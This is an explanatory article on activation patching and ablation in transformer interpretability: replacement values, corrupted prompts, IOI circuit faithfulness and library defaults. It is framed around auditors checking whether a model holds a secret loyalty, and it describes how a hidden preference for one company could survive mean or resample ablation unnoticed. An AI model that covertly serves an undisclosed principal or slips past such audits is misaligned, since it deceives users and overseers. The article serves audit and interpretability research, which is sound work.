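# Expert judgment in activation patching and ablation, and whether software defaults can replace it in loyalty audits

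## What patching and ablation do, and what the software leaves to the user

Activation patching and ablation are techniques for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on an input, changes some of the network's intermediate values, and compares the output with that of an unaltered run. If the output changes, the altered part played some role in producing it. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computation, and researchers mostly apply them to language models.

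Free libraries make the change in a few lines of code, but the user still has to decide what the new numbers should be and which comparison would be informative. Experienced people decide this partly from knowledge that nobody has put into software. That gap matters most when someone outside the field has to rely on the result. An auditor, for example, might want to know whom a model serves, and in particular whether it has a secret loyalty, meaning a disposition to advance the interests of some person or organisation (its principal) without disclosing this to users, operators or auditors. With the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), the auditor can run every experiment a specialist can, but running them well is harder.

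### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which receive text as tokens (words or fragments of words). GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that researchers still use for teaching and testing, splits "Eiffel" into three tokens, so "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" has ten. The model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each vector has 768 numbers, so the vectors for this phrase form a 10 by 768 array. The quick-start example for nnsight, a library for reading and editing these vectors, prints this shape.

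The running vector at each position is the residual stream. It passes through a series of layers, twelve in the smallest GPT-2, and each layer adds something to it. Attention heads, twelve per layer, bring in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") then transforms what is at each position without looking at the others. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

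$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_{12} + m$$

where each *h* is the output of one head and *m* is the output of the MLP layer. The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions, which is why it makes sense to ask what a single component contributed. Any of the vectors in this process, whether a head's output or the residual stream itself, is an activation.

At the end, the model turns the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits *l* into probabilities, with $p_i = e^{l_i} / \sum_j e^{l_j}$. Researchers routinely use the difference between two logits, called the logit difference, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If the logit for "Paris" is 2 points higher than the logit for "Rome", the model makes "Paris" about 7.4 times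 as probable.

### One experiment in three runs

TransformerLens is another widely used library, and its documentation page *transformer lens.patching* illustrates patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The aim might be to find which components carry the landmark's identity to the place where the model produces a city.

1. **Clean run.** The researcher gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations. The top answer is "Paris".
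2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher gives it "The Colosseum is in" and notes the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", which now favours "Rome". Nothing is wrong with this prompt. "Corrupted" only means that it lacks the behaviour under study.
3. **Patched run.** The model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place, say the output of one attention head, the software overwrites the activation with the one from the clean run. Everything downstream of that place then computes on the transplanted vector.

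The patched output usually falls somewhere between the other two. To put it on a scale, the online textbook chapter *Activation Patching* divides the recovered part by the whole gap:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

For example, if the logit difference is +5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and +3 in the patched run, the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean run's value. Recovery can also fall below 0 or above 1.

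The researcher then repeats the third run for each place they want to test, which produces a table of scores. Patching every head in the smallest GPT-2 takes 144 runs. Patching the residual stream at every layer and position of a seven-token prompt takes 84.

Even reading the table takes some thought. If two prompts have equal length and end in the same words, the vector at the final "in" is identical in both runs before the first layer, so patching it there has no effect. After the last layer, the vector at that position fully determines the logits for the next word, so patching it restores "Paris". Both scores are guaranteed in advance, so the informative result is the layer in between where the score climbs, because by then attention heads must have carried something about the landmark to the end of the sentence.

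A high score shows only that the activation carries something that differs between the two prompts and affects the chosen answer, which is less than newcomers tend to assume. The experiment cannot detect whatever part of the model works out that the next word should be a place, because that part does the same job in both runs.

### Ablation, circuits and the IOI task

In ablation, the researcher replaces an activation to remove the information it carries, then checks how the model's behavior changes. This doesn't require an activation from a clean run. The replacement may be a vector of zeros (zero ablation), the component's average over a set of prompts (mean ablation) or its value on another prompt (resample ablation), and the choice can affect the results. Resample ablation is a kind of patching, so the two terms overlap. *What is activation patching?*, the introduction to a smaller library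 called graphpatch, notes that people tend to say "ablation" when the new value is a constant and "patching" when it comes from a run under different conditions, but then uses the words interchangeably.

Ablation and patching differ in what they disturb, which affects how to interpret a result. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" contains several facts: the text is English, it concerns a location, and the landmark is the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that ablating an activation affects the output if the activation matters for any of these facts, whereas patching from a well-chosen second prompt changes one and holds the others fixed. They therefore recommend patching over ablation in most situations.

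Much of the published work uses these experiments to find a circuit, a set of components and connections said to carry out one task. The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". To do so, it has to detect that "John" has appeared twice and output the other name. In a 2022 paper, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for this task in the smallest GPT-2 model. Its key parts include the name mover heads, which are attention heads that attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy the name into the answer.

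IOI suits patching well. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt of the same length whose right answer is "John". The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" measures the behaviour directly. A component that only promotes names in general raises both logits, so its effect cancels out in the difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two uses of these experiments. In exploratory work, the researcher patches components one at a time to see which ones matter. In confirmatory work, the researcher starts with a proposed circuit, replaces all activations outside it at once, and checks whether the behaviour remains. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task by itself. If the full model has an average logit difference of 4.0 and the isolated circuit has 3.6, the circuit keeps 90% of it. Size also matters. Heimersheim and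 Nanda would be more impressed by a circuit that keeps 80% of the performance with 1% of the components than by one that keeps 90% with 10%. The percentage also depends on which replacement activations the researcher uses, so the same circuit can have different faithfulness scores under different tests.

### What the libraries automate

With TransformerLens, the whole patched run fits in a few lines. In the sketch below the researcher has to supply `eiffel`, `colosseum`, `place` and `pos`:

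```
logits, saved = model.run_with_cache(eiffel)

def overwrite(activation, hook):
    activation[:, pos] = saved[hook.name][:, pos]
    return activation

patched = model.run_with_hooks(colosseum, fwd_hooks=[(place, overwrite)])
```

The first line runs the clean prompt and saves the activations. The small function copies one position's vector from the clean run, and the last line runs the corrupted prompt with that function attached at the chosen place. Before such libraries existed, a researcher often had to rewrite the model's own code to reach its intermediate values. The libraries now support most open models. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, counts 48 model architectures and 9,000 models that the April 2026 release can load. That release did not change the two library functions in the sketch.

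The libraries differ in how much of the experiment they package.

| | TransformerLens (patching functions) | nnsight | pyvene |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Loops over layers, positions or heads, overwrites, records a score for each | Runs the user's own lines inside the model's computation | Applies the edit that the user describes in a configuration |
| Replacement value | The saved clean activation | Whatever the user assigns | An activation from a second prompt, or another type the user picks |
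| Prompts | User | User | User |
| Direction | Clean into corrupted | Follows from the user's code | Follows from which prompt the user names as "base" |
| Metric | User, with no default | User | User |

TransformerLens automates the most. Its general patching function takes the corrupted prompt, the saved clean activations and a metric, and ready-made versions for heads, MLP layers and the residual stream supply the remaining settings. Only the argument names indicate the direction of patching, from clean to corrupted. The source code, reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025), doesn't check which prompt shows the behaviour, so a user who swaps the two runs the opposite experiment and gets a table that looks just as orderly. The documentation recommends prompts with the same number of tokens, but the functions that patch by position copy position 4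 to position 4. If the clean prompt is longer, they run without an error and can put a vector for "Tower" where the corrupted prompt has "is".

nnsight packages less and permits more. Inside a block of code the user writes ordinary assignments to any internal value, and version 0.8.4, from November 2026, also comes with instruction files for AI coding agents. Its quick-start example sets the output of GPT-2's first layer to zero at every position. As a demonstration of the syntax this is fine. As an experiment it would be useless, because that output is the entire residual stream: with every position blank, the later layers have nothing left of the prompt, and the model gives the same prediction whatever the sentence was. Patching has the same trap. COAI Research's *activation patching* lists replacing a layer's whole output among its common mistakes, since every layer then shows perfect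 recovery. TransformerLens' ready-made functions for the residual stream avoid it by patching one position at a time, and here at least a piece of expert judgment already sits in the code.

In pyvene, a library from Stanford's language-processing group, the user chooses a "base" prompt to intervene on, a "source" prompt to take activations from, and a layer, component and position. The tutorial *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024) uses "The capital of Spain is" as the base and "The capital of Italy is" as the source, and swaps three of the 768 numbers at position 3. Positions count from zero, so the edit lands on the fourth token, "Spain", but a comment in the code calls it the third. A reader who trusted the comment would think the edit was at "of". Pyvene's intervention types include zeroing, adding noise, plain swapping and several that search for directions by training. None is named mean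 ablation, so a user who wants it must choose a set of prompts and compute the average.

None of the three supplies the comparison needed to interpret a patched score. graphpatch's example runs the clean prompt, runs the corrupted prompt with the patch in place, and passes both outputs to `evaluate_intervention`, a function the user has to write. It never runs the corrupted prompt without the patch. Without that run, the user cannot compute recovery or tell whether the patch restored "Paris" or the corrupted prompt would have produced "Paris" anyway.

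### Tacit expertise

Tacit expertise here means practitioners' knowledge that the code does not contain. Some of it is in print and some passes from person to person, but a user with only the library has none of it. A small example is knowing that the recovery after the last layer is always perfect. Another is knowing the vocabulary, which varies between sources. Heimersheim and Nanda use "noising" for patching activations from a corrupted prompt into the clean run, and "denoising" for the reverse. In the course notes of the Bau Lab at Northeastern University, "noise patching" means putting in random noise or zeros. "Causal tracing" has two meanings in the literature, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using the term.

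Their guide is the best-known attempt to write this knowledge down. According to the forum version of *How to use and interpret activation patching*, an earlier draft went to trainees of MATS, a programme for people entering AI safety research, in July 2023 under the title "Everything Activation Patching". The public version followed in 2024. Nanda had also written the first version of TransformerLens, but the guide was evidently still needed. The two researchers present their advice as experience and opinion, which seems right given how little the field agrees on methods. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found "little consensus on the choice of hyperparameters or methodology" in the literature. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) reports the same problem with ablation, where some researchers add random noise to a component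 and others set it to zero.

Written advice can also go out of date when the software changes. The 2024 guide discusses using the raw logit of the right answer as a metric. That metric has an arbitrary baseline, since adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Shifting the logits so that they average zero helps, and the guide mentions that TransformerLens does this by default, but it no longer does under the new way of loading models in version 3. The TransformerLens migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behaviour, and users must now switch on the old processing if they want it. Someone who follows the 2024 advice with the 2026 library gets a somewhat worse metric and no error message. The logit difference avoids the problem because a constant added to both logits cancels.

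Where to patch is the one choice that a library can largely take over by brute force, by trying every head or every position. The others remain with the user, and in the IOI task they look like this:

- **What value?** The output of a name mover head could give way to zeros, to its average over many sentences, or to its value on a different sentence.
- **Which prompt?** A corrupted prompt might swap the two names, introduce a third, or change their order, and each of these tests for something else.
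- **Which direction?** Copying clean activations into the corrupted run asks what is enough to bring "Mary" back. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run asks what the model cannot do without.
- **Which metric?** A component can look important by logit difference and irrelevant by accuracy if its contribution never changes the top answer.
- **Is the result believable?** A patch can produce "Mary" by pushing the model into a state that no ordinary sentence would put it in, and the output alone does not distinguish this from a real finding.

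## Choosing the value that replaces an activation

When a researcher ablates an attention head, the later layers still read a vector in place of the head's output, so the researcher has to choose that vector. The choice can change the measured effect of a single component severalfold, and it can determine whether a whole circuit seems to work at all.

### Five replacement values

Let $h(x)$ be a component's activation on the prompt $x$, and let $D$ be a reference set of prompts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) lists four replacements for $h(x)$ that researchers use. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson) adds a fifth.

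| Ablation | Replacement for $h(x)$ | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Everything the component wrote | Nothing |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[h(x')]$ | Whatever varies across $D$ | Whatever is the same across $D$ |
| Resample | $h(x')$, with $x'$ drawn from $D$ | The connection to the current prompt | Whatever is the same across $D$, in a vector the component really produces |
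| Gaussian noise | $h(x + \varepsilon)$, with $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ | Some of the information about $x$ | The rest, depending on $\sigma$ |
| Optimal | The constant $a^*$ that disturbs the output least | All information about $x$ | Whatever fixed signal helps the model most |

The constant in the last row is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, L\big(M(x;\, h \leftarrow a),\; M(x)\big)$$

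where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x;\, h \leftarrow a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. No formula gives $a^*$ directly. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it step by step with gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks.

Zero and mean ablation are easy to confuse because both replace the activation with a constant. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, writes the activation as $h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is the average over the reference prompts and $\delta(x)$ is this prompt's deviation from it. Mean ablation removes only $\delta$, while zero ablation removes both terms. So a head that writes nearly the same vector on every prompt looks unimportant under mean ablation, even if later layers rely heavily on that vector, but may look vital under zero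 ablation.

Researchers have mostly used Gaussian noise to corrupt a prompt, adding it to the token embeddings, the vectors the model starts from. Li and Janson class this as a partial ablation, since the new activation still depends on the input $x$. They tested it on factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, completes correctly. The model assigned the right answer an average probability of 30.6% on the original prompts, 12.3% after they added noise to the subject's name, and 8.7% after they replaced the name with a fitted constant.

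### Averaging activations and averaging effects

Mean and resample ablation give different results however many samples the researcher draws, because mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the model once, whereas resample ablation runs the model on each sampled activation and then averages the effects.

Suppose a component outputs 9 on half of all prompts and 11 on the other half, and the next part of the model computes $|h - 10|$. The result is 1 on every prompt. Here is what happens when a researcher ablates the component:

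| Ablation | What the next part receives | Result | Change from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 | +9 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Resample | 9 or 11 | 1 | 0 |

With these numbers, zero ablation shows a large effect, mean ablation shows a small effect in the opposite direction, and resample ablation shows none. Resample ablation correctly shows that the model doesn't use the difference between 9 and 11. Zero ablation correctly shows that deleting the component would make the next part produce a number far outside its normal range. The mean result is the hardest to defend, because the component never outputs 10 and no prompt makes the next part produce 0. Optimal ablation would choose 9 or 11 and give the same result as resampling.

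If $f(x, h)$ is the model's output on input $x$ when the component has the value $h$, mean ablation computes $f(x, \mathbb{E}[h])$ and resample ablation estimates $\mathbb{E}[f(x, h)]$. These are equal when $f$ is linear in $h$. For example, if $h$ had a mean of 10 and the next part computed $h - 10$, both would give 0. But transformers contain many nonlinear steps, including the MLP layers and the softmax inside each attention head, so there is no reason to expect the two to be equal in practice.

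Resampling makes results noisy. McGrath and colleagues took replacement activations from 15 other prompts for each ablation. Averaged over these replacements, the ablated layer's own contribution to the answer fell to about zero, as it should, but the effect varied a lot from one replacement to the next. A user who resamples from a single prompt may see a quite different table with another prompt.

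### The IOI circuit under different tests

A real circuit can also get several scores. When Kevin Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit, they replaced the outputs of the attention heads outside it with means and found that 87% of the logit difference between the two names remained. They took the means over sentences with the same templates but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These sentences still describe people giving things to each other, but no name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer.

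In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reran the test with different settings. Replacing activations with those from individual three-name sentences, rather than with an average over such sentences, gave systematically lower scores. The difference was statistically clear when they ablated nodes but not when they ablated edges.

Ablating a node overwrites a component's output for every later component that reads it, while ablating an edge overwrites it for only one of them. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, so some connections outside the circuit stayed intact, such as the one from the heads that attend to the previous token to the name mover heads. When Miller and colleagues cut those connections too, the score rose to nearly 150%, according to their forum post, *Transformer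 circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. This means that the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model does. A score of 100% would match the model, so 150% is less faithful than 87%.

The circuit also specifies token positions, for instance that a certain head matters only at the second "John". Ablating at every position, instead of following the circuit's positions, consistently lowered the score. In another circuit, which completes the documentation of a Python function, following the specified positions lowered the score instead, so no simple correction would convert one kind of score into the other.

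The score also depends on how many sentences the researcher averages over to get the mean. It rises steadily with more sentences, and about four were enough to reproduce the original 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over so few sentences still favours particular names and pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, whereas a larger average only removes the information. If they are right, the small sample explains part of the gap between 87% and 100%.

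Most of these are defensible ways to run the test. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same set of choices. They also point out that Wang and colleagues would have trusted the circuit less, and perhaps chosen different edges, if they had seen a score above 100% or below 0%.

### When the correct circuit depends on the ablation

Perhaps one of these tests is right and the others are mistaken. This is hard to check in GPT-2 because nobody knows the true circuit, so Miller and colleagues turned to models whose circuits are known. Tracr compiles a short algorithm into the weights of a small transformer without training, so its user knows in advance what each part does.

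One such model, X-Proportion, reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". Given "y, x, z, x, w", it returns 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. One of its connections runs directly from the input to the only attention head in use. The only information the model uses from this connection is the position of each letter.

Resample ablation of the connection gives the head the activation from another string. The third letter is in third place in every string, so the positional information is unchanged, the model still works, and the connection seems superfluous. Zero ablation removes the positional information, so the model fails and the connection has to be in the circuit. Both tests are correct and the model is fully understood. The two circuits differ because working out the positions is part of the task under zero ablation, but the positions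 are given under resample ablation.

This had already distorted a published comparison. Arthur Conmy and colleagues graded three automatic circuit-finding algorithms against an answer key based on zero ablation, although the algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation to it. None recovered the key completely. After Miller and colleagues replaced the key with one based on resample ablation and adapted two of the algorithms to score edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

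They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". A request for the circuit behind a set of prompts is therefore incomplete unless it also states how to switch off the rest of the model. In the IOI case, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the components that determine that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should include only those that determine which name.

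A commenter on the forum post added that averaging over ordinary web text would also erase the information that a name comes next, so mean ablation over web text should work about as well as zero ablation for that purpose. "Mean ablation" is therefore an incomplete description until one names the dataset, and the post's author agreed. The same applies to resampling, because whatever is constant across the reference prompts survives, and the user chooses those prompts.

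Suppose a model favours one company whenever it recommends software, and an auditor's reference prompts all ask for software recommendations. A component that carries the preference may produce the same activation on all of them. Mean and resample ablation would then replace that activation with the same value, preserving the preference, and the auditor would find no component responsible for it. To expose the preference, the auditor has to include reference prompts on which it is absent, or use zero ablation and accept the side effects.

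### The case for natural activations

Some researchers would still prefer resample ablation almost regardless of the task, because it is the only one of the five that always writes a vector the component really produces. The fullest argument is in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 method from Redwood Research for testing explanations of a model's behaviour. Zero and the average may both lie outside the region that a component's activations occupy, just as 10 was not a possible output in the example above. Training never shaped what the model does with such a vector, so ablation can make a component look more useful or less useful than it is. The appendix gives the example of a model that predicts numbers and happens to predict higher ones when an irrelevant module is set to its mean. Mean ablation then makes the module look useful on data where the predictions are already too high,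 and harmful on data where they are too low.

A constant can also act as a signal that a module is off. If a backup module then takes over, the ablated module looks dispensable. A wrong but realistic value would not trigger the backup. McGrath and colleagues call resampling "probably the most principled" choice, partly because constants may not reproduce peculiarities of real activations, such as a few unusually large entries. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean only slightly more principled than zero.

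These are good reasons to distrust zeros and means, but they don't resolve the X-Proportion case. The resampled activations there were natural, but the test still left out the connection because every string shared the same positions.

A natural activation can also carry a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that Pythia 2.8B, an open model, uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it ranked the right sport first about 33% of the time, which is chance. Resample ablation of the whole model gave 0%, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, and the model answered with that sport. The isolated circuit also scored 0% under resampling. The circuit still contributes to the task, since ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with either method.

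Li and Janson write that a replacement can hurt the model through deletion, the loss of information about the prompt, or through spoofing, the insertion of false information. The false information may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with what the other components still carry. If a researcher takes a head's output from a sentence about Gary and patches it into the model's run on a sentence about Mary, the head's output and the other activations are each natural by themselves, but perhaps no sentence would produce them together.

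Li and Janson argue that only deletion should count towards a component's importance, and that optimal ablation comes closest to isolating it. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss with the component fixed at $a$. The loss under resample ablation is an average of $g$ over many values, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum:

$$g(a^*) = \min_a g(a) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[g(h(x'))\big]$$

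Zero and the mean are values of $a$, so the inequality covers them too. Since all four methods delete all the component's information about $x$, any loss above $g(a^*)$ must come from spoofing.

On the IOI task the excess was large. For the median attention head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. If the argument is right, spoofing accounts for more than four fifths of the damage that resampling did to the median component, and by this measure resampling did worse than mean ablation. A well-matched prompt mostly removes the problem. When Li and Janson resampled from the same sentence with different names, the ratio rose from 17.7% to 88.9%. A gap remained in circuits. With 1,000 edges kept, the circuits they found under optimal ablation had a 32%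 lower loss than those found with matched prompts, and an 88% lower loss than those found with ordinary resampling.

Optimal ablation can understate a component's importance because the fitted constant can contain a lot about the task, even though it contains nothing about the individual prompt. If the right answer were "Paris" on every prompt in $D$, the fitting could find a vector that produces "Paris" by itself, and the component that normally works out the city would appear useless. The method also needs a new round of fitting for each circuit, which makes it impractical for algorithms that test many candidate circuits.

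Miller and colleagues' claim still holds after the comparison. Naturalness is a reason to prefer resampling once the reference prompts are chosen and well matched, but it doesn't help in deciding what those prompts should have in common.

### Removing a circuit and isolating one

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, repeated their zero-ablation experiments with another replacement value, and the main findings held, which is surprising if the choice of value matters this much.

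Li and Subramani had extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers were consistent, meaning that mostly the same components recurred across examples of a task. But they were not specific, because removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Circuits made of individual neurons in the MLP layers were specific but not consistent. The consistency results come from comparing lists of components, so the replacement value used in the later ablations cannot affect them. The other results relied on zero ablation, and Li and Subramani reran those ablations using each component's mean over the task's corrupted prompts.

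Two quantities summarise the outcome. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses from removing the circuit than from removing a random set of the same size and type, as a share of its normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy points a task loses from removing its own circuit, minus the average loss from removing other tasks' circuits. EAP-IG and RelP are two fast methods for choosing the components.

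| Circuits | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The accuracy drops under the two ablations were also correlated, at 0.97 for the circuits of heads and MLP layers and 0.80 to 0.86 for the neuron circuits. The agreement was weakest for the RelP neuron circuits of two Llama models, whose necessity fell from 0.48 and 0.49 to 0.39 and 0.36. Addition also looked more specific under mean ablation in three of the models, but none of these differences reverses a conclusion.

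The IOI score may have moved so much despite this because the tests differed. Li and Subramani removed circuits, while Miller and colleagues, like Wang's team before them, isolated one, which means writing replacement values into most of the model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which traces individual predictions to the parts of a transformer that they need, reports results for both kinds of test. When the researchers removed the important components, zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points. When they kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values.

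Zeros do best in the isolation test, but the result is misleading because they also delete the components that push against the answer, which can raise the answer's logit above its value in the intact model. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a forum post on models with mostly zero weights, reports that zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation for the same performance. Zero ablation was used for the rest of the project, though the post says in hindsight that the mean might have given more faithful circuits. The same procedure also found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate at a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. One commenter suggests that, with enough nodes to choose from, a search can remove a set whose errors cancel out, and proposes ablating random or deliberately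 unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of always ablating all of them.

Other removal experiments mostly agree with Li and Subramani. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B cut performance on school maths problems by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found the same top-ranked component for factual recall in GPT-2 small under zero, mean and swapped activations, though the sizes of the effects differed. *Thinking Sparks!* is an exception, because mean ablation lowered the score from about 60 to about 50 for both a set of reasoning heads and a comparison set. This hardly distinguished the two sets, so the researchers used zero ablation instead.

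Zero ablation and mean ablation give similar results partly because they write nearly the same number when a unit's average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods in several model families by removing the units most involved in grammatical agreement. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where the averages were tiny, the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and lowest in GPT-2, at 0.541. GPT-2's averages are often well away from zero, and researchers have done most of the IOI work on that model.

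## Choosing the corrupted prompt

Choosing a replacement value often meant choosing prompts, because ablation preserves whatever the reference prompts have in common. The problem is worse in patching. If a component computes the same vector on the clean and corrupted prompts, copying that vector from one run to the other changes nothing, however heavily the model relies on it. Patching therefore traces only the difference between the two prompts, so readers need to see both to interpret a table of patching scores.

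### What a pair of prompts can trace

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the choice with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If the corrupted prompt is the Italian version, "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching locates the components that track the language. It may miss those that retrieve the Colosseum's location, since the model may use the same ones in both languages. If the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in", only the landmark changes, so patching finds the components that identify the landmark and look up its location, but not those that detect that the text is English. A third option is to compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of", which keeps the landmark fixed and locates the components that select which fact about it to retrieve.

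These experiments all study the same sentence, and they could produce three different lists of important components without any of them being wrong.

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to change the names in the IOI sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The last column below follows from what each corrupted sentence still shares with the original.

| Names in the corrupted sentence | What changes | What patching can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
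|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | The names, with the same roles and order | Where the model represents the names | What registers only that the first name occurs twice |
| John and Mary … Mary | Who gives and who receives | Components that carry the recipient's name or its position | Which of the two a component carries |
| Mary and John … Mary | The order of the names, with the first person still giving | Components that carry the recipient's name | Components that carry only its position, which is second both times |
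| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Components that detect the repetition | Components that only predict that a name comes next |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and no name occurs twice | Nearly everything specific to the task | What each component does |

A newcomer might miss that the second and third rows test different things, because both make "John" the right answer. A component that passes on "the answer is the second name" carries different information in the two runs of the second row, but the same information in the two runs of the third. Running both experiments is therefore useful, since a component that scores well only in the second row is probably tracking position.

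Varying the position alone, with "Mary and John … John", would be more direct, but the right answer is then still "Mary". The clean and corrupted runs therefore have nearly the same logit difference, so the recovery formula divides by a number close to zero.

### Adding noise or swapping a word

Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words works on any sentence and saves the user from having to think up a second prompt. Kevin Meng and colleagues used this method in the 2022 study that located factual recall in the middle MLP layers of a language model. The user still has to choose how strong to make the noise, since with slightly weaker noise the model can often give the right answer anyway.

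Zhang and Nanda tested whether results like these hold up when the researcher swaps in a similar word instead, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". For factual recall, they assembled 145 pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in each pair having the same number of tokens but different answers. They patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but this peak hardly stood out with the swap. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was 2 to 5 times as high with noise.

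Noise doesn't always give the more concentrated peak, though. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the swap gave a peak up to four times as concentrated as noise did for addition and subtraction, and the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication. Zhang and Nanda conclude that the choice of corruption affects the results in ways that are hard to predict, but they don't claim that the results with noise are illusory.

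They also compared the methods on 500 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. They corrupted the second "John" by changing it to "Mary" or adding noise to it. They then patched one attention head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. In the table, 9.9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. KL divergence measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved.

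| Metric | Heads found with both | Only with the swap | Only with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | None | 3.0 |
| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10, 3.0, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7, 11.10 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10 |

As Zhang and Nanda stress, the two methods detect different heads under every metric. But under the logit difference, the metric they recommend, the methods disagree on only one head.

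The difference between swapping tokens and adding noise was larger on another task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. The swap replaced "45" with "01", which makes almost any two-digit ending valid. With logit difference as the metric, the swap identified five heads, four of which earlier researchers had found with more elaborate methods. Noise identified only three of those five, along with two other heads and three that seemed to make the model worse.

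### Evidence that noise breaks the mechanism

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise, besides removing information, may keep the later layers from working normally, because the model was never trained on noisy embeddings. They support this with three observations from the IOI task.

The first piece of evidence concerns the name mover heads, which copy the answer. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After the swap, they do the same with the roles of the names exchanged. After noise, they put only 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other one. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, because a model that can't detect which name occurred twice has no basis for choosing between them, and it might split its attention the same way on an ordinary sentence with three different names.

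The result for head 0.10 is harder to explain away. On clean prompts, this head helps the model by attending from the second "John" to the first and signaling the repetition. But in the noise experiment, restoring its clean output appeared to make the model worse, most clearly when measured by probability and KL divergence. The head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, probably because it is in the first layer and reads the noisy embeddings directly.

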